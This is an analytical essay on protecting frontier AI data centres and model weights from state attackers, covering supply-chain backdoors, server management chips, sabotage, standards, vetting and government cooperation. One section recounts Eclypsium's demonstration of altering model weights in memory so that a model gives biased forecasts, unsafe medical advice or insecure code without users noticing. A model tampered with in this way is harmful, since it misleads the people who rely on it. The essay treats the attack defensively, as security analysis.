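A secure building does not protect a data centre from equipment that arrives already compromised. Harris and Harris say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as backdoors for sabotage. They add that such backdoors have already been found in Chinese transformers, but they cite a news story rather than a technical examination. The dependence on Chinese parts is better supported, and it matters even if none of the parts has a backdoor, because a supplier can also stop delivering. Harris and Harris predicted that China would quietly delay shipments to American data centres, and conceded that the delays would look like ordinary shortages.

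Programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, fans and electrical switches, come from a wider range of suppliers. Harris and Harris think defenders underrate them as a route for attack. An attack on these controllers can shut down a data centre's cooling even when its servers and encryption are working perfectly.

Buyers can inspect what they receive. Thiergart and colleagues, following public guidance from NIST, recommend X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests of critical parts, along with using several suppliers wherever the market allows. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control everything from the mine to the installation of each component. No commercial data centre could meet that standard soon. Intelligence about which few suppliers a foreign service has penetrated would be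 much more useful, because buyers could then concentrate their inspections on those suppliers.

More public evidence exists about baseboard management controllers, the chips that supervise servers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and others. runZero's scans found 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. Cyber Security News reports that in June 2025 CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, added a flaw that let attackers bypass a controller's login remotely to its list of flaws known to be exploited. It was apparently the first flaw in this kind of controller to be listed.

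NVIDIA calls the controllers "a potential compromise plane", because they often run outside normal security monitoring and an intruder can persist in them undetected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study of existing standards, warns that a break-in at this level can spread across a cluster of servers. It recommends isolating the management network and protecting it as strictly as any other system on the site.

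Harris and Harris want an American-made replacement for ASPEED's chips that is simple enough for outsiders to audit, with government purchase guarantees to create demand. The simplicity would probably help more than the place of manufacture. Several of the brands in runZero's disclosure are American, and a firmware flaw can be exploited wherever the chip was made. Commercial researchers found and published these flaws, so even without a classified briefing, builders have good reason to isolate the controllers.

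### Eclypsium's demonstration with Nvidia

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker could do after getting into this layer. Companies normally check that a model is genuine when they load the file. The weights then sit in the memory of the server or accelerator, where a component with enough privileges can change them. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the model a company checked and the one giving answers, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

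The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes two tests in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that a subtler change could make a model write insecure code, and names the host server as the easiest target.

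Eclypsium has an interest in the result because it sells monitoring for AI data centres. Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups, and *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, the company's own announcement (Garland, 2026), says that Nvidia was also a partner in the research. Nvidia, which was launching its own security platform at the time, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. According to 何, two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings.

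The tests show fairly convincingly how much harm an attacker with privileged access can do, but they provide much less evidence about how hard it is to get that access in a well-run data centre. In an isolated network, the attacker would need an insider or a component tampered with before delivery. The limit on outgoing data would not help, because altering a few weights doesn't require anything to leave the building. A site that protects only against theft could therefore pass all its tests and still run a sabotaged model. The remedies are memory that the host cannot write to and repeated checks of the weights while the model runs.

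Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA on its findings, so in this case the information went from a company to the agencies, although the NSA may already have known.

### Gladstone's site visit

Destroying equipment requires no access to a model. On Harris and Harris's tour with former special forces operators, the visitors asked who made the fire alarms, who constructed the building, and where the minerals in the accelerators were processed. They found the protection very uneven. For instance, visitors would have struggled to photograph the server halls, but could easily have done something more serious, which the report redacts.

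Data centres have no common set of security rules. Operators mostly provide the security their tenants' contracts require, so a large tenant could raise the standard by asking for more.

The visit produced the report's best-known claim, that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion facility for six months or more. The claim combines several people's estimates. The operator estimated that destroying one key component would cost under $20,000, while a budget of under $30,000 appears elsewhere in the report. The site's security chief estimated the repair time, but not the cost of the attack.

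The report withholds the method, the component and the site, so outsiders cannot check the claim. They also cannot tell whether losing the component would stop the whole building or only part of it, which depends on how many similar units the site has and whether it keeps spares. The redactions are sensible, because the people who described the attack asked Harris and Harris not to spread it. The long repair time is the most believable part of the claim, because critical components are on back-order for years.

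An owner can act on that part without learning the secret. If a $2 billion facility has a useful life of about four years, leaving it idle for six months wastes roughly $250 million. Spare components worth several million dollars would be cheap insurance against sabotage, fires and storms, but the spares have to be ordered early and stored where the same attack cannot reach them.

To block the attack itself, the builder needs people who know how such operations work. Former operators can supply much of that knowledge, as they did on this visit. But Harris and Harris want physical security to make attacks traceable to the state behind them, so that it has to fear retaliation. They don't expect it to make a data centre impenetrable. A company can install the sensors and preserve the evidence, but it needs a government intelligence agency to identify who sent the attackers.

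### Public rules, secret rules and costs

Most of the written rules for a protected data centre are public, including the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), the source of the 100-decibel figure, was for official use only until someone obtained it through a freedom-of-information appeal.

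| Measure | Main source of the rules | What a private company can get |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, doors, alarms | ICD 705 and its technical specifications | Full text |
| Protected cabling | CNSSI 7003, a government instruction | Full text |
| Shielded rooms and racks | NSA specification 94-106 | Full text |
| Limits on equipment emissions | TEMPEST/1-92 | A version with parts removed |
| Encryptors between sites | FIPS 140-3, a federal standard | Commercial products; Type 1 only with a government contract |
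| How much shielding one site needs | A TEMPEST specialist's assessment | Little without a government sponsor |
| Defence against sabotage | Operators' experience | Advice from former operators |
| Which suppliers are compromised | Intelligence reports | Only what an agency chooses to share |

An agency would help less with the design drawings than with the decisions behind them, such as where to spend money and whom to distrust. Commercial standards offer little guidance on emissions in particular, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that they rarely recommend adequate controls outside classified sites.

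Cost is the weakest part of the public record. The figures people quote are the value of the facility that Harris and Harris visited, the price of attacking it, and Nevo's tens of billions of dollars for full-scale government data centres. None isolates the extra cost of building to ICD 705 or shielding a hall to 100 decibels. On a $2 billion site, an extra 2% would be $40 million and an extra 20% would be $400 million. A company might pay $40 million without much argument, but $400 million would buy a lot of accelerators. A builder could narrow the range by pricing the same hall with 50 and with 100 decibels of shielding before asking an agency which level the hall needs.

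## Whether companies could reach the same security without the agencies

A company may leave a server hall unshielded because shielding costs too much, or because it doesn't know how well foreign intelligence services can eavesdrop. Of these, only the lack of knowledge is a strong reason to involve an agency, and only if nobody else can supply that knowledge.

### Who bears the loss from a theft

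A firm doesn't bear the full cost of a breach, as IAPS points out, because part of the harm falls on national security and even on the firm's competitors. It is therefore likely to spend too little on prevention. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its owner $3 billion and everyone else $12 billion, and a $600 million security programme would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

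Benefit to the company: 0.1 × $3 billion = $300 million

Benefit to everyone, company included: 0.1 × $15 billion = $1.5 billion

The programme is well worth its cost, but the company would lose $300 million by paying for it alone. Gekker and colleagues add that each layer of protection costs much more than the last, so the gap should be widest at SL5.

Weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and if the theft in the example cost the owner more than $6 billion, the company would pay for the whole programme unprompted. But the owner still has its own copy after a theft, so its loss depends on how the thief uses the stolen one. A criminal who resold cheap access to the model would take customers away, whereas an intelligence service that used it in secret might take none. Companies therefore have more reason to guard against criminals than against the states that SL5 is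 meant to stop. This reasoning doesn't apply to sabotage, because the owner of a wrecked data centre bears much of the loss.

Buyers could also insist on better security, but many care mainly about protecting their own data. A hospital that pays for an AI service wants its patients' records kept safe, but it loses little if someone steals the provider's model weights. Buyers also can't easily tell a secure data centre from an insecure one. IAPS thinks a common standard would help, because companies could use it to prove their security to customers, insurers and investors. Demand has less effect further up the supply chain. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have limited bargaining power over AI hardware because so few companies make it.

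On balance, the premise that companies will spend too little on security is fairly convincing for theft by states and less so for other threats. Besides subsidies, purchasing rules and binding standards, Gekker and colleagues suggest tax relief. A finance ministry or a regulator could run any of these measures.

### The July 2026 agenda

In an agenda published in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues estimate that laboratories can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to need active support from the national security community.

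The researchers began with five interviews, having invited 30 people, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers counted existing efforts in each area. They combined the results in a formula:

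Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Partnerships between government and companies to invest in AI security ranked sixth for importance, with a score of 38.5, but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 0.17. These scores imply a denominator of about 226 in the cost-effectiveness formula, compared with about 4 for the most cost-effective project, an online library of security guidance. The experts evidently thought that partnerships were much more important than the library, but that they were far harder to set up or already had many people working on them.

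Partnerships' sixth place is sensitive to individual ratings. Before averaging, the researchers converted a rating of 5 into 100 points and a rating of 4 into 10. If all 14 participants rated partnerships, one person changing a 5 to a 4 would lower the average by about 6.4 points, enough to push partnerships out of the top ten.

The time estimates came from chapters written by individual authors, who drew partly on their own experience, and not from the vote. The chapter on partnerships gives no basis for its figure of five years. According to the chapter, only government can provide isolated facilities at secure locations, physical separation and counterintelligence. The counterintelligence claim is convincing, since companies have no power to investigate foreign spies. The other two are doubtful, because Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to build isolated networks and hardened halls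 themselves.

The agenda's disclosure of interests is unusually full. Three authors work for Irregular, including two founders who own shares in it. The disclosure lists partnerships among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, and says that Irregular's researchers helped design the method. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Four authors work at RAND, which the agenda suggests as a neutral body to bring government and industry together. RAND gave the disclosure to outside reviewers and had them check for bias. That is a reasonable precaution, but a small group of acquaintances is still not a representative sample.

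### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, which produced Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, is the nearest thing to an industry effort without the agencies. It started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead the task force. Senior people from laboratories, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and government set its direction. A second group, which had about 100 members by March 2026, does the technical work. The people acknowledged in the draft include OpenAI's chief security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief security officer.

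The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to be running at SL5 by then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months for the switch. Because the switch has to be this quick, the first draft mainly covers work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart now also runs a technology lab that is building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI laboratories.

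If the agenda's five years began in July 2026, SL5 would arrive in mid-2031 at the earliest, at least a year and a half after the Task Force's target. Part of the gap may come from the difference between having the option of SL5 and using it. But the draft thanks three of the agenda's authors for contributing, so even people who work together have not settled on a date, and both dates are little more than informed guesses.

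The draft identifies staff as the main area where companies may fall short. It sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with checks that range from basic screening to interviews with the employee and referees. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance system, but they are unsure it would stop an SL5 attacker. Government investigators can look more deeply into a person's life than an employer can, and lying to them can be a crime. The draft lists classified contracts, information from government and new legal powers as possible remedies.

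The draft does not say that an agency must help design the chips. Another of the main unsolved problems it identifies is detecting poisoned data that could corrupt a model. It describes this as a matter for research and does not suggest that an agency already has the answer.

The Task Force can't show what companies would achieve entirely alone. According to MATS, its specialists include people from the US intelligence community, and its draft builds on government rules for rooms and computers that handle classified information. The Task Force does show that much of the agencies' experience reaches industry through published rules and former officials. Former officials can pass on good habits and sound judgement, but the law still forbids them to reveal current secrets.

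### Civilian standards

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, in a passage about data centres for military and intelligence use. It named the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST to lead the work. The security agencies therefore had a leading role in the main civilian route to better security from the start.

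NIST published its first contribution, the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on 27 July 2026. It compares AI data centres with the scientific supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides the computing system into four zones: one where users and outside data enter, one where administrators control the machines, one where the accelerators run, and one for storage. The threats it covers include accelerators that don't clear their memory between jobs, which may expose one customer's data to the next, and attacks that corrupt models by disturbing neighbouring memory cells in GPUs, which researchers have demonstrated.

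The remedies are mostly familiar. Operators should keep detailed logs, check every user and device continuously, use hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, and have a person approve critical actions. Guo and Tomlinson also want security designed in from the start, because fixing problems early costs less.

The draft would not get a company close to SL5. It covers only the computing system and leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project. It sets no limits for radio emissions or for how fast data may leave, though it mentions that some high-security sites restrict the rate. Guo and Tomlinson describe their advice as basic and say no established standards exist for AI data centres. NIST's legal remit also excludes national security information, so its guidelines can't bind systems that handle it without approval from the responsible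 officials.

The public could comment on the draft until 25 September. By early December NIST had published neither the comments nor a revised draft, so it is unclear whether operators objected to the cost or specialists to the gaps. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), encouraged companies to comment. It noted that the draft places more of the burden on operators than on tenants or model owners, and that voluntary NIST documents often end up in government contracts. Wiley Rein earns fees by helping companies write such comments, but it is right about the contracts, which made NIST's general catalogue of security controls compulsory for many federal suppliers. A finished standard could therefore give companies a commercial reason to improve their security, even if no law required it.

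NIST could base a standard on secret knowledge without an agency's staff working in a chip company's design office. The agency could tell NIST what limit to set, and NIST could publish the limit without the reason, though this would have the drawbacks of any unexplained requirement. NIST and the NSA already write guidance together, and in October they published advice on AI incidents with CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The link looks weaker so far for data-centre standards. NIST held a workshop in July 2026, and NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists organisers from NIST and a military supercomputing programme but none from the NSA.

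### Publicly funded research and CHERI

Governments can also pay for security research that anyone may read, such as CHERI, a design for safer processors. The research institute SRI International and the University of Cambridge began it in 2010 with money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which does not gather intelligence.

CHERI addresses one of the most common kinds of software flaw. A program normally finds its data through a pointer, a number that gives a location in memory. If a program has 100 bytes of data and an attacker makes it read the 101st, an ordinary processor may return whatever is there, perhaps a key. CHERI replaces the pointer with a "capability", which also records where the data begins and ends and what the program may do with it. The processor checks these limits on every access and blocks any attempt to read the 101st byte. A hidden tag marks each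 genuine capability, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to forge or alter the capability. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits plus the tag, so pointers take up twice as much memory.

In 2020 Microsoft's security researchers estimated that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have blocked at least two thirds of the memory flaws reported to the company in 2019. CHERI's designers needed no secret briefings to achieve this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, has encouraged the work, but foreign customers can read the specification, so CHERI's value doesn't depend on trusting GCHQ.

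CHERI also shows how slow this route is. Arm delivered test boards in 2022, twelve years after the project began, with help from a large British government programme. Commercial use since then has mostly been in small specialised chips. Research grants can produce a good design without giving any manufacturer a reason to adopt it. Existing software needs recompiling and sometimes rewriting, and the first processor maker to adopt the design pays for it while others get most of the benefit.

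An accelerator could use CHERI in the small processors that run its firmware, but CHERI would not protect against a probe inside the package or a signal on the power line. IAPS wants DARPA to appoint programme managers for AI hardware and for physical supply chains, and to fund work on side channels. It also notes that independent researchers struggle to study today's accelerators because the designs are secret. Grants for side-channel research would achieve more if chipmakers also had to give the researchers access to their chips.

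### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

If an agency only reviewed finished products, a company could keep it out of the design. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the country's telephone network. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury to check its equipment and source code for hidden security risks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who held British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the next year the government set up an oversight board under a senior GCHQ official.

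The reviewers found many defects. In its 2019 report, the board described one product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some of them old and with known flaws. The board blamed the defects on poor engineering, and the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Any competent reviewer with the source code could have found these problems, so they are weak evidence that a review needs an agency's secrets.

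The centre had more trouble proving that the code it read was the code that ran in the network. Huawei's process for turning source code into working software was so untidy that reviewers often could not reproduce the result, so they might approve one version while telephone companies installed another. A chip reviewer faces a harder form of the same problem, because a clean design proves little unless someone can show that the factory followed it exactly. Checking this means taking sample chips apart layer by layer, and other chips from the same production line could still be different.

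Review also gave Britain little power to get problems fixed. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering, but the board reported in 2019 that it had seen no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before, and that it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk. In July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around other chips, and the centre could not expect to assess the redesigned products properly.

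An American agency reviewing an American accelerator would probably get more cooperation, and a maker that wanted government contracts would have a reason to fix the problems the agency found. But Huawei's engineering problems had built up over years, and inspectors who came in at the end could only describe them. For a chip, late review works best if the reviewers know they will see the next version and the maker has agreed in advance to act on their findings.

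### Breaches at the agencies

The agencies' own record should lower expectations of what their help can achieve. In 2016 an employee of the CIA's hacking unit stole a large part of the unit's tools, and the agency did not notice until WikiLeaks began publishing them the following March. An internal inquiry estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is as much data as the weights of several leading models. The inquiry said the CIA might never have known about the theft if the employee had given the files to a foreign state instead. It also found that users shared administrators' passwords and that the unit had few barriers between its most sensitive tools.

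In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the NSA had lost. North Korean hackers used one of the agency's own tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Government vetting of AI laboratory staff would create similar records, which would also need secure storage.

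These cases don't prove that agencies are worse at security than companies, because agencies attract more determined attackers and neither side publishes enough for a fair comparison. The CIA's hackers presumably knew very well how an insider could steal files, yet their unit didn't protect its own files against this. An agency can therefore give good advice about attacks while setting a poor example of daily discipline. A company that copied an agency's buildings and rules without checking whether people followed the rules would have the same weakness.

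### Whether AI is narrowing the agencies' lead

The agencies' lead in knowledge varied even before AI. IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis about 16 years before academics published it. GCHQ's mathematicians devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, only four years before American academics published the same method. In 2012 analysts found that the Flame spyware had forged a Microsoft signature using an unpublished attack, but academics had demonstrated a closely related one in 2008.

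Commercial and academic researchers may even have been ahead of the agencies on processor security. Researchers at Google and several universities found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let one program read another's secrets on most of the world's computers, and disclosed them in January 2018. Rob Joyce, then a White House official and later one of the Task Force's advisers, said that the NSA had not known about the flaws. Outsiders cannot verify this. If it is true, the agency missed one of the most important chip weaknesses of the decade.

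Gekker and colleagues recommend that writers of standards draw on large companies as well as government agencies, since both see attack techniques that most researchers can't. A cloud company that defends millions of customers may know more than the NSA about some intruders, but it has more trouble identifying them. After a breach in 2023, OpenAI judged that the attacker was acting alone and did not tell the authorities, according to IAPS. OpenAI may have been right, but a foreign intelligence service would try to look like a lone hacker, and an agency could have compared the evidence with what it already knew.

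AI makes it easier to find flaws. In a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and 18 that were already there. Models have improved considerably since then. A chip company can let them search its complete circuit description and firmware, while a foreign service has to work from the finished chip unless it steals the design. AI may therefore help the company defend its own products more than it helps the foreign service attack them. But the foreign service will have similar tools, so the company has to search thoroughly just to keep up.

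The NSA reportedly asked AI firms to pause or narrow their cryptography research. This request would make most sense if public results were approaching something the agency wanted kept secret, but it would also make sense if the agency feared that someone would break a common cipher before users could replace it. The reports alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but in either case the agency no longer controls how fast cryptography advances.

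AI helps much less with facts that aren't in the design, such as whether a foreign service has recruited a technician at a packaging plant. The agencies' lead on such facts is probably as large as ever. Research can, however, partly establish how sensitive that service's radio receivers are, because a laboratory could build a better receiver and at least find a lower limit for what a state can do.

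Even a short lead can also be valuable in hardware, because a chip's circuits are fixed well before it ships. In the earlier example of the 2030 chip, suppose the NSA knows of an attack in March 2027 and public researchers discover it two years later, after the chip has taped out. If AI let public researchers find the attack within three months of the NSA, the designers could still respond without the agency's help. For a flaw that only new circuits can fix, AI would have to cut the agencies' lead from years to months before their advice lost its value. For firmware, which the maker can update after sale, a lead of a year or two already matters much less.

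## Clearances, contracts and pace: the difficulties of working together

An agency's two-year lead over public research helps a chip company only if the warning reaches its designers while they can still act on it. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the NSA learns of the voltage attack described earlier, which exposes the keys in an accelerator's root of trust. The agency wants the company's 2030 chip to have a separate voltage regulator for the root of trust, which would hide the voltage changes that reveal the keys. The company is just starting work on that chip and will settle the architecture by the end of June, so the NSA has six months to get the regulator added. Most of the obstacles are not technical. For example, none of the company's staff has a security clearance.

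### Clearing the company and its architects

The NSA cannot discuss classified information with a chip company's chief architect unless the architect has a clearance. According to a RAND study of government vetting, people can get a clearance only if a government agency sponsors them and their job requires access to classified information. A chip company that sells only to commercial customers has neither a sponsor nor such jobs. The NSA would first have to create the need, for instance with a small study contract.

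The company then needs a clearance of its own. Officials check who owns and controls it, and its most senior managers need clearances too. One item on the government's foreign-influence questionnaire is whether the company earns 30% or more of its revenue from foreign customers, as a leading chip designer probably does. That doesn't rule the company out, but it can lead to negotiations over safeguards. GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned chipmaker, went through such a review after it bought IBM's chip factories in 2015. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018), it formed an American subsidiary, which signed a Special Security Agreement and then took over IBM's defence contract. Such agreements typically put cleared American directors in charge of classified matters.

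The architects' own clearances take longest. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported average times for defence contractors' staff in 2026. The last row of the table applies these times to the example, on the optimistic assumption that the company already has its clearance.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
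| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |
| Result, if the case starts on 1 January 2027 | 17 July | 1 September |

Both dates fall after the architecture is settled. To hold Top Secret clearances by 1 January 2027, the architects would have had to apply in early May 2026, eight months before the NSA knew of the attack.

Official figures can understate the wait for a clearance. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees government vetting, gives 60 days for Top Secret cases, down from 157, but this covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The Council also counted more than 152,000 pending investigations by mid-2026, up from 98,000 in January, so waits could grow again.

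AI may shorten clearance times. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that the clearance agency uses AI for many small decisions that it then passes to a human. Even if the investigation took no time, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days, because the decision is the longest stage. The architects would then get their clearances on 27 May and have about a month to change the chip.

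The Council reports that roughly 80% of people start work before their vetting ends, though only about half the agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision lets someone begin a job, but an agency would be reluctant to reveal a valuable attack method to a person who has only that.

### Colleagues who can't hear the reason

Even when a few architects have clearances, they work with hundreds of people who don't. Normally only American citizens can get a clearance, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2020 that about 40% of highly skilled semiconductor workers in the United States were born abroad. Many of them have become citizens, so the share who can't get a clearance is smaller. But the estimate leaves out staff in other countries, and Nvidia, for example, designs much of its networking hardware in Israel.

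Export law is a separate barrier that applies even to unclassified work. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) explains that companies need a licence for each foreign person who sees technical data on chips designed specifically for weapons and other military equipment. An accelerator with features that only the military wanted might fall into this category, although an ordinary one does not.

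In 2019 the State Department clarified that these restrictions do not apply to a chip whose military functions have not yet been programmed. A company can therefore have a programmable chip made abroad and let authorised staff load the sensitive part afterwards. For an accelerator, this could work for the alarm thresholds of tamper sensors, but it would not help with the voltage regulator, which is a physical circuit that everyone working on the layout can see.

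Companies can also use technology control plans for controlled data that isn't classified. These plans specify which data foreign employees may see. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends them to AI laboratories as an alternative to excluding foreign researchers.

Architects with security clearances can discuss a classified attack only in an approved secure room, but the chip's circuit description is stored on the company's ordinary network, where hundreds of engineers edit it. The architects have to leave their notes in the room and write a requirement without giving the reason for it. A colleague who needs space on the chip may then want to delete a voltage regulator, not knowing that it protects against the attack.

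The company could treat this like an unexplained demand from a large customer by recording the requirement, making someone responsible for it and attaching a test. That should stop anyone from deleting the regulator, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished layout will defeat the attack. Someone who knows the attack therefore has to inspect the layout a year or more later. If that person has left, a replacement without a clearance will need another eight months to get one. Even cleared staff can be delayed, because the government now monitors them continuously. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can block a move to a new programme, and that companies can't reliably predict when one will be resolved.

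### The private vetting scheme in the SL5 draft

AI companies can vet staff without waiting for the government. Thiergart and colleagues propose a five-level scheme in which everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for government clearance applicants. A person's level depends on their access to protected models and critical systems.

| Level | Checks | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
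| 1 and 2 | Private SF-86, with new screening every 18 months at level 1 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Private SF-86 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Reporting travel, acceptance of the two-person rule |
| 5 | The same interviews, with new screening every 13 months | Special rules for guardians of the weights, restrictions after leaving |

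The scheme also assigns levels to outside developers, so it could cover engineers at a chip supplier. A private scheme can include foreign citizens, which makes it more useful than government clearances for much of the industry.

Its main weakness is that a company can check the answers only against sources private firms may lawfully use, so it can't, for instance, consult intelligence files to find out whether a friendly foreign contact is a known recruiter. Thiergart and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from level 5. A foreign service would then usually have to recruit or deceive two people instead of one.

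Private vetting does not speed up the voltage requirement, however, because an architect who has passed level 5 still has no right to hear a government secret. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas where government and industry should cooperate. Cooperation could save time if the government agreed to reuse a company's findings, but the government would still have to check whatever the company couldn't.

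### Trade secrets, lawsuits and suppliers

The NSA would want to see the design to judge whether the regulator will work. The company has reason to hesitate, since the government also buys from its competitors and agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in one of them, Intel. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, but an adviser who has seen one company's design can't forget it when advising the next. Agencies also rely on contractors who may work for competitors. The company would at least keep control of its files if reviewers came to its offices instead of taking copies away.

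Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear. If the regulator makes the chip unreliable, customers will sue the company, which may not be able to tell the court why it added the part. In 1988 the Supreme Court gave military suppliers some protection in such cases if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. A commercial chip that follows voluntary advice probably falls outside that protection. A company that rejects the advice and then suffers the attack is no safer, because its shareholders may ask why it ignored the NSA.

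The attack probably threatens other companies' accelerators too, so the NSA would want several competitors to add regulators. Competitors who agree on a change that raises everyone's costs can look like a cartel. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further, protecting companies from certain lawsuits, including competition cases, when they share threat information under its rules. The Act covers security vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them, but it gives no general protection to a company that hands over complete chip designs or follows bad advice.

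The act has also been unreliable. It expired at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. A chip takes about three years to reach the market, so a company's lawyers will be wary of a plan that relies on protection lasting a few months at a time.

Even if the lawyers agree, the requirement has to reach the suppliers. Power components on the board, parts inside the package and TSMC's manufacturing process all affect how steady the voltage is. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to pass security requirements down through their suppliers' contracts, and to look into suppliers four or five steps removed. A contract can specify a voltage limit without revealing the attack. But if a Taiwanese engineer proposes a cheaper part that meets the limit, someone who knows about the attack has to decide whether the part is good enough, and can't explain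 a refusal.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

The American government has tried to work with commercial chipmakers on secret projects before. In 2004 the Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress by a director of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An NSA office managed a contract with IBM, then the only American company able to make the advanced chips the department and the NSA needed under secure conditions.

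The NSA was a customer as well as an adviser. Both its arm that protects American systems and its arm that intercepts foreign communications needed the chips, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005). The contract was "take or pay" (Department of Defense, *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, 2006), so the government paid for an agreed amount whether or not it used it. The government needed this guarantee because its small orders couldn't compete with those of commercial customers, as the National Academies point out.

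The programme was cheap by chip-industry standards. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) lists $53 million for 2010 and $35.5 million for 2011, though the NSA also contributed money. Mak put the initial cost of an advanced factory at several billion dollars.

By August 2014 the programme had 64 approved suppliers, but only IBM offered advanced technology. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing processes after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In testimony, Mak counted anything of 90 nanometres or less as leading-edge, but commercial makers had introduced 90-nanometre processes around 2004, and by 2015 Intel was selling 14-nanometre processors.

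IBM then sold its factories to GlobalFoundries. The government kept the contract through the new subsidiary, but either side could leave at each annual renewal. The Potomac Institute estimated that the contract brought in less than 2% of GlobalFoundries' revenue. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometre process, which left the programme's main supplier at 12 to 14 nanometres. Nvidia last used a comparable process for its leading accelerators in 2017, and its Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process. An AI company that insisted on a trusted foundry of this kind would be several generations behind its competitors.

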